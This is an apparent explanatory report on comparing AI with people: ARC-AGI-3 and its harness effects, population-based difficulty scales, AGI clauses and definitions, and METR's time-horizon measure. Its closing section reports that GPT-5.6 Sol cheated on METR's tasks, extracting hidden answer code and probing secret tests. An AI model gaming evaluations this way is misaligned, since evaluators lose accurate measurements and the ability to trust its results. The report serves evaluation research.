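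Better reporting would at least let readers see such problems. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people provided the baseline, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Reporting is also patchy in studies that use people as judges, as the translation studies did. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of 284 papers on computer-generated text, found that many left out basic facts about their human evaluations, even though the reviewers gave credit for any mention of them.

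### A human baseline from 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, designed its newest test around human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal themselves. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so prior knowledge should matter little. The foundation found in trials that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

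These two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that people can solve, whereas an AI system's score also depends on how efficiently it plays. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, the basic score for a completed level is

(h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI takes. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it gets 25% of the credit. A person who solved every level but took twice the baseline number of actions would also get 25%, so a human result of "100%" does not mean that everyone would score 100. The baseline comes from people playing each game for the first time, according to *Schema* (2026). The count leaves out any reasoning the AI does between moves, so it can think for as long as its budget allows.

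AI scores rose very quickly after March.

| System | Setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, March 2026 | Official test | Below 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The foundation also recorded 99.9% for the same model with a "provider adapter", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter.

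OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup held its models back. The company let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with OpenAI's. A standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other, but people remember what they have tried and why, so letting a model do the same seems fair when comparing it with people. By that comparison, AI went from almost nothing to about the human baseline in roughly half a year. The March scores did not show how close AI was to that baseline, and part of the apparent gap may have come from the harness.

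The choice of games also matters, because people are playing them for the first time but an AI may have seen them before. The foundation found signs that models had trained on its two earlier tests, which used grids of numbers that stood for colours. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't name the test or the colours. For the new test, the foundation published only 25 games and held back 110.

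### Scales based on the whole population

Romero and colleagues propose replacing single baselines with scales based on everyone in the world. Researchers would then report, for example, that a model can handle questions that one person in a hundred can answer, instead of reporting that it beat a particular group of volunteers. Such a scale could extend well past the average person and most experts, so it would still be informative after AI had passed an ordinary baseline.

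They started with questions from five sources that publish how many people answered each one correctly, including PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. A language model rated how heavily each question draws on 18 abilities and areas of knowledge, in levels from 0 to 5 or more. Other language models then estimated the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. Their instructions described the people who had taken the test and told them to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for what adults forget after leaving school. Each estimated share p gives a difficulty level

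L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in 10 can answer a level-1 question, one in 100 a level-2 question and one in 1,000 a level-3 question.

The original ratings assumed a base of 10 for every ability, but the estimated base was about 5.1 for knowledge and 17 for attention. This means about one person in 26 can answer a level-2 knowledge question, but only one in 289 can answer a level-2 attention question. A model at level 2 on both would be much further ahead of most people in attention than in knowledge, and the uncorrected levels would not show this difference.

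The weak point is the language models' guesses about the world. To check them, Romero and colleagues gave models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. The guesses were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average on ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The subgroup's unadjusted rate correlated more strongly with the true TIMSS results (about 0.83) than the models' guesses did (0.5 to 0.7).

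Estimating results for the whole world from a few tests is harder than estimating a full sample from part of it, and nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity to check the estimates against. For comprehension, the base was close to 1, which would mean that questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. A population scale is a sound idea, but these numbers are too rough to show that a model has reached a particular human level. Measuring tasks by how long experts take, as the research organisation METR does, also avoids a single pass mark and needs less guesswork, though the results still depend on which experts are timed.

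### Whether to compare AI with people at all

The main argument for human baselines is that scores mean little without them. In 2023 the best systems scored 54% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions in ordinary language, and we know this was poor only because people scored 87%. Despite their criticisms, Romero and colleagues consider comparison with people essential for judging when AI can automate a task and for explaining risks to policymakers and the public. A baseline can also reveal a bad test. When people do worse than chance, as they did on Ying and colleagues' question about supportive remarks, the answer key is probably wrong, and testing only models might never reveal this.

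In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to what such tests encourage, even when the tests are accurate. They use the name "Replacement Paradigm" for the habit of comparing AI working alone with people working alone. Because developers improve what benchmarks reward, they argue, these comparisons lead to AI that substitutes for workers, which can lower wages and leave people with less influence. The tests give no credit for skills that matter in a partner, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team worse, because people found it harder to tell when to trust it.

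Kulveit and colleagues would also test teams. In their proposed first experiment, software developers would fix real problems from public projects, and the researchers would compare people alone, AI alone, and two ways of working together. They would then check whether people had become better at solving problems unaided. Such studies cost more than running a model on a fixed set of questions, and people vary in skill, including skill at using AI. The researchers would therefore keep tests of AI alone as a first screen and save full team tests mainly for systems close to release.

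The claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers is plausible but hard to establish, because companies would have commercial reasons to automate work whatever researchers measured. One figure in the paper is mild evidence against the claim. In Anthropic's data on how people use its models, the share of tasks classed as helping a person rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%. But this figure describes how customers use AI, and developers may still be aiming to replace workers.

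The case for testing people and AI together is stronger for deliberate misuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a test of whether AI can help somebody build a biological weapon already tests the two together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. Tests of AI alone are still needed for harms it could cause without a human partner, such as breaking into computer systems.

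## Artificial general intelligence as a trigger in contracts and policy

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Few human-parity milestones have had so much money depending on them. The companies changed the test at least twice and then apparently dropped it, and OpenAI never declared that it had built AGI.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

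OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's intellectual property if OpenAI achieved AGI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the clause kept OpenAI's most important invention from becoming an investor's property. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had achieved AGI.

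The charter's wording suits a mission statement better than a contract. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most hours worked or most wages paid. Suppose an AI outperforms people at all desk work but no physical work, and desk work accounts for 45% of hours and 60% of wages. The AI would then count as AGI if we measure work by wages, but not if we measure it by hours. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests in the answer, because an early declaration would have freed OpenAI from its obligations, while Microsoft was better off with a late one or none.

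In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a different test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Somebody might have had to judge whether the systems could earn that much before they had done so, although a sum of money looks easier to check than the charter's wording.

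Profit depends on competition as well as on what a system can do. If OpenAI had a system that could do any job, but rivals sold equally good ones and pushed its profit margin down to 1%, it would need $10 trillion in sales to make $100 billion. With a much less capable product and a 40% margin, it would need only $250 billion in sales. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

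In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the effects of a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The agreement moved the final decision from two interested parties to the panel, but the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and the companies did not publish one. In February 2026 they stated only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

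Microsoft and OpenAI next amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also offer all its services through any cloud provider. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge concluded the same.

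| Version | How the companies would know AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board decides | Commercial rights to the new technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems can generate about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and rights to research methods |
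| April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Nothing, because fixed dates apply |

The switch to fixed dates suggests that AGI makes a poor contractual trigger, though it does not prove that the concept is useless, since the companies may have had purely commercial reasons for the change. The companies never interpreted the charter the same way, but they could agree on when a date had arrived. The clause also gave no warning of anything. It was still in force in 2025, when developers began adding safeguards against biological misuse, but this triggered nothing in the contract.

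### Two attempts to make AGI measurable

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single milestone with a scale. It has five levels above "no AI", most of which compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
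| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The restriction to skilled adults matters because most people cannot translate Chinese at all, for example, so a system that translates it better than the median adult may still be terrible. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT Emerging overall, although they thought the best language models were already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

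The paper does not list the tasks or specify how many count as "most". Read literally, its definition would make a system an Expert AGI if it reached the 90th percentile on 51 of 100 tasks and did very badly on the other 49. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is close to the Expert level but sets the number at 90% of non-physical tasks. Someone would still have to find and test skilled adults for every task, and the dispute over Chinese translation shows that this is difficult even for one task.

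*Levels of AGI* also has a separate scale for autonomy, from a tool under a person's full control to an independent agent. The paper argues that a system's risks depend on both its capability and its autonomy, because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. The OpenAI–Microsoft clause had no autonomy scale.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for it using ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used account of how human abilities divide up, and award up to 10 percentage points for each.

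| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that rate, gaining the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, until early 2029. But three of the ten abilities did not improve. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which covers continuing to learn from experience, so extending the trend for that ability gives no date.

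A system can also get a high total score while lacking one ability entirely. Suppose one system scores 10 on nine abilities and zero on storing memories, while another scores 9 on all ten. Both total 90%, but the forgetful system could not learn a job over its first few months, while the other could probably do most desk jobs tolerably well. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare such a forgetful system to a person with amnesia.

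One remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The even system would then get 9 out of 10 and the forgetful one zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also get zero, which would hide the progress between them. I doubt any single number can avoid both problems, so the table of ten scores is more useful than either average.

It is also unclear what should count as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the ways developers cover up a model's weaknesses, such as giving it a huge amount of text to read each time because it cannot remember anything. It seems right to discount these when deciding whether a system resembles a human mind, but an employer or a criminal only cares whether the system does the job.

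The score is not much use for judging danger, either. OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, but the model's total of 57% would not have been a reason to add them. The score gives all ten abilities equal weight, although knowledge and reasoning probably matter far more for that risk than hearing does.

### What policy texts mean by superintelligence

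Policy texts refer to superintelligence more often than to AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

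A ban on systems that beat everyone at essentially everything is clear enough for signatories to know what they are opposing, but a regulator could not enforce it as it stands. A developer does not know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so by the time tests showed that a system met that description, the developer would already have built it. An enforceable ban would need to apply earlier, for instance to a certain amount of training compute or to systems that can do most of the work of AI research.

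In September 2026 an executive order from President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" a much wider meaning. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and defines the new term as whatever US law already calls AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, that means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes a program that recommends films.

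*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and that the order cites no other consultation. The name therefore had little to do with measurement. The order also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a proper definition for Congress.

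On 29 September, the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that the accord uses "super intelligence" to refer broadly to AI. Its commitments concern frontier models, the most advanced ones, whether or not those models outperform people.

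Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies commit to monitoring their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. By early December, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

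The accord may therefore affect how companies behave, but its title doesn't indicate how capable AI is. This can mislead readers, because "superintelligence" was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Roll Call published *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) six days before the order. Anyone who applied the government's new vocabulary to that headline would think the two politicians wanted to ban all AI.

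Other politicians have refused to adopt the new meaning. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and that Representative Ted Lieu predicted Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. Lieu's version would be more informative than the president's, but "close to" would need to be defined before it could appear in a law.

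### Whether AGI marks a turning point

Human-level AI may be important even if it is poorly defined, and the best case for treating it as a turning point is about power. Rulers and employers have always needed large numbers of people to work, fight and invent things, and people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human participation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that someone trying to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but would need far fewer people if AI could do those jobs. Once AI can replace people at everything, a government or company may no longer be limited by how many people it has or whether they will cooperate.

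A simple formula helps explain why the last few tasks might matter so much. Suppose AI does a share s of the work on a research project instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then runs

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast as before.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of the project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | People no longer limit it |

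As long as people do even 1% of the work, and nobody can replace them, they can stop the project by walking out. They lose that power once AI does all the work, so their bargaining power could disappear quite suddenly even if AI improves smoothly. The formula leaves out other limits, such as electricity and the time experiments take, so the real speeds would be lower. It also gives a reason not to wait for the milestone, because a project running ten times as fast could already be dangerous.

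*AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear test in 1945, which left observers in no doubt that the bomb worked. People could argue for years about whether AGI had arrived, and businesses and governments would not learn from an announcement what to do next. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the economic effects to depend on adoption, which takes decades, and on how much power people choose to give AI systems.

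A defender can reply that changes without a clear date can still be enormous. Nobody could name the day cities stopped needing horses for transport, but the number of horses still collapsed. Adoption may also be much faster where people are competing for power than in ordinary businesses. An army losing a war has a strong reason to hand over decisions to AI quickly. But Kapoor and Narayanan are right that ability alone does not remove anyone's leverage. An AI that could run a police force changes little until somebody puts it in charge, and a law requiring human officers could preserve the need for their consent well after AGI.

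Another difficulty is that AI abilities may stay uneven for a long time, as Toner argues. If she is right, AI will replace people in some roles many years before others, and the date when it can do everything may not be the important one. Defenders of that date could answer that it still matters because whoever has the last missing skill keeps some bargaining power. This seems right for an economy as a whole but is much less convincing for a coup, which might need only soldiers, police and some officials to be replaceable. Automating AI research also doesn't require AI to have unrelated skills, such as cutting hair.

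*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. It also argues that the promise of generality lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it, and it favors several specific goals instead. The OpenAI–Microsoft clause supports at least the complaint about consensus, since the charter defined AGI as outperforming people at most work, while the contract reportedly defined it as $100 billion in profit.

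Defenders can avoid much of this criticism by dropping the term "AGI" and describing the event they mean, as AI Impacts does in its survey question about tasks. The argument about power does not need the term, but it does depend on several kinds of human leverage, which could end at quite different times. People convinced by the argument would learn more by tracking how many people an army, a government or an AI laboratory still needs, and whether those people could stop it by refusing to work.

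## METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress that doesn't require anyone to decide when AI has matched people. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted a measure in human terms because benchmark scores were rising quickly but their real-world meaning was unclear.

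Benchmark scores are also hard to compare with one another. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7%. Its questions are clearly harder than those in MMLU, an older test of knowledge, but the scores don't show how much harder. METR's tasks range from very easy to very hard, and METR places them all on one scale, the time people need to complete them.

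METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become unusually influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. They also credit the chart with helping to prompt people such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders to call for a slowdown in AI development.

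### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program scores the result, so people and AI systems can attempt it under similar conditions.

METR then times professionals on the tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR recruits them mainly through its staff's professional networks. Recruits need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years' relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task. METR pays them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time.

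About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

The recorded times could be too low or too high, depending on whose work they are meant to represent. METR expects the bonuses to bring them closer to the fastest a person could manage. But the people METR times are new to the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that someone who does similar work every day would probably be quicker. A two-hour task is therefore best understood as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

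Next, the AI system attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR checks the attempts for cheating and then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The slope β is how much the log odds, on the left-hand side, fall each time the task length doubles. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles.

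Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. At 80% success, the log odds are log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon:

120 / 2^2.3 ≈ 24 minutes.

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
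| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

If the slope were 1.2 instead, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

The first model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. Many employers would care most about 99% reliability, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

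### What the number does not mean

METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not to how long an AI system can work by itself. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure would therefore often be useless.

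METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. The parts of a long task depend on one another, as when fixing one bug in a complex program reveals the next.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of anyone's job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program cannot score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. For research inside OpenAI and Google, for example, Naam estimates that the 80% horizons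 are 1/33 and 1/41 as long as those extrapolated from METR's chart.

### How fast horizons have grown

Horizons grew from a few minutes in 2023 to about half a day in early 2026. The first four estimates below come from METR's announcement of version 1.1, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
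|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR usually describes the trend by its doubling time. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

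| Source of the estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| Update, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold.

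Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from a change of tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated growth from 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times for mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better, but it also thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

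It is hard to tell whether the November figure reflects a further acceleration. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for growth since 2023, and it is longer than the January estimate for growth since 2024. There is better evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2023 than over the whole period, because METR's estimate of 196 days for the whole period is well outside that interval.

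Anyone who extended the original trend would have underestimated progress in 2026. On 14 January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case recent growth was faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By November, the best models had reached about a working week, roughly the 40 hours that Cotra had put at the 80th percentile of her forecast. METR had changed the tasks again by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but her central forecast was probably too low, even though she was an expert on the measure and had allowed for faster growth.

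### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

A doubling time treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether from two minutes to four or from ten hours to twenty. METR's formula assumes much the same about tasks, since the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which is the same for every system:

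log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI system's ability, and f converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's formula with the same slope for every system.

The fitted curve rises fairly steadily for most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. These two tenfold increases look identical on METR's chart.

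To test whether the curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the groups of related tasks into five parts, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each part. Their estimates were more accurate than METR-style ones on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so this correction hardly changes the estimates for recent models.

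METR's published horizons also matched the ability scores in the new analysis almost perfectly once Nguyen and Fithian put both on the same scale. The corrected horizons matched less well. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how ability at these tasks has grown, even where its minutes are wrong. The criticism casts much more doubt on the unit than on the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

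The unit matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. The curve could have another flat stretch or a steep one, and METR's straight line cannot show either. Horizons could jump from weeks to months after a modest improvement in AI if the stretch is flat, or barely move while AI keeps improving if it is steep.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined whether errors in the human times could have created the trend. It repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as different people's times typically differ, the horizons would be too long or too short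 by a factor of 2.3.

This pattern makes sense because if every recorded time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth in horizons. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

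METR's estimates of how long tasks take people leave out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR records three hours, even though half of those who tried it had not finished by then. Allowing for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's tasks became too easy for the best models within about a year of the first paper. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of them. Measuring more would be expensive. At METR's pay rates, having four people each spend 40 hours on a task would cost between $12,000 and $40,000, including bonuses.

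The shortage explains the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. It runs from 5.3 hours, which would make the model no better than Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. Cotra does not take the estimate of 12 hours literally, because the tests were nearly saturated and the times for many of the long tasks were guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

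Under this formula, the estimates quickly become unstable as success rates rise. With a slope of 0.6, a model that succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 13 hours. At 75% the horizon is about 57 hours, and at 90% it is about 200 hours. If there are only ten such tasks, one or two more successes are enough to raise the estimate from about 57 hours to about 200.

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, made a similar complaint about the older set of tasks. Only 14 of them were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models, so getting one or two more right could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which test skills that AI companies deliberately train for. The post argues that a chart of what companies are training for is a poor guide to other skills, though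 it does not accuse them of trying to look good on METR's chart.

METR partly answered this in version 1.1, which doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more and so cut the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But more tasks of the same kind don't show whether progress carries over to other work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, which is better evidence that it does, at least where a program can score the answers.

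### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not reliably estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports more detected cheating than for any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also hid code in some of its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests would check.

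METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways, and R&D World's article on the evaluation gives the figures with those attempts excluded.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given here, as the estimate is far beyond the longest tasks |

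The upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

*GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains why leaving out the cheating did not solve the problem. The model had cheated on some of the most informative tasks, so METR had to discard the data it needed most. Because there were so few long tasks, little data remained to determine where the curve crossed 50%.

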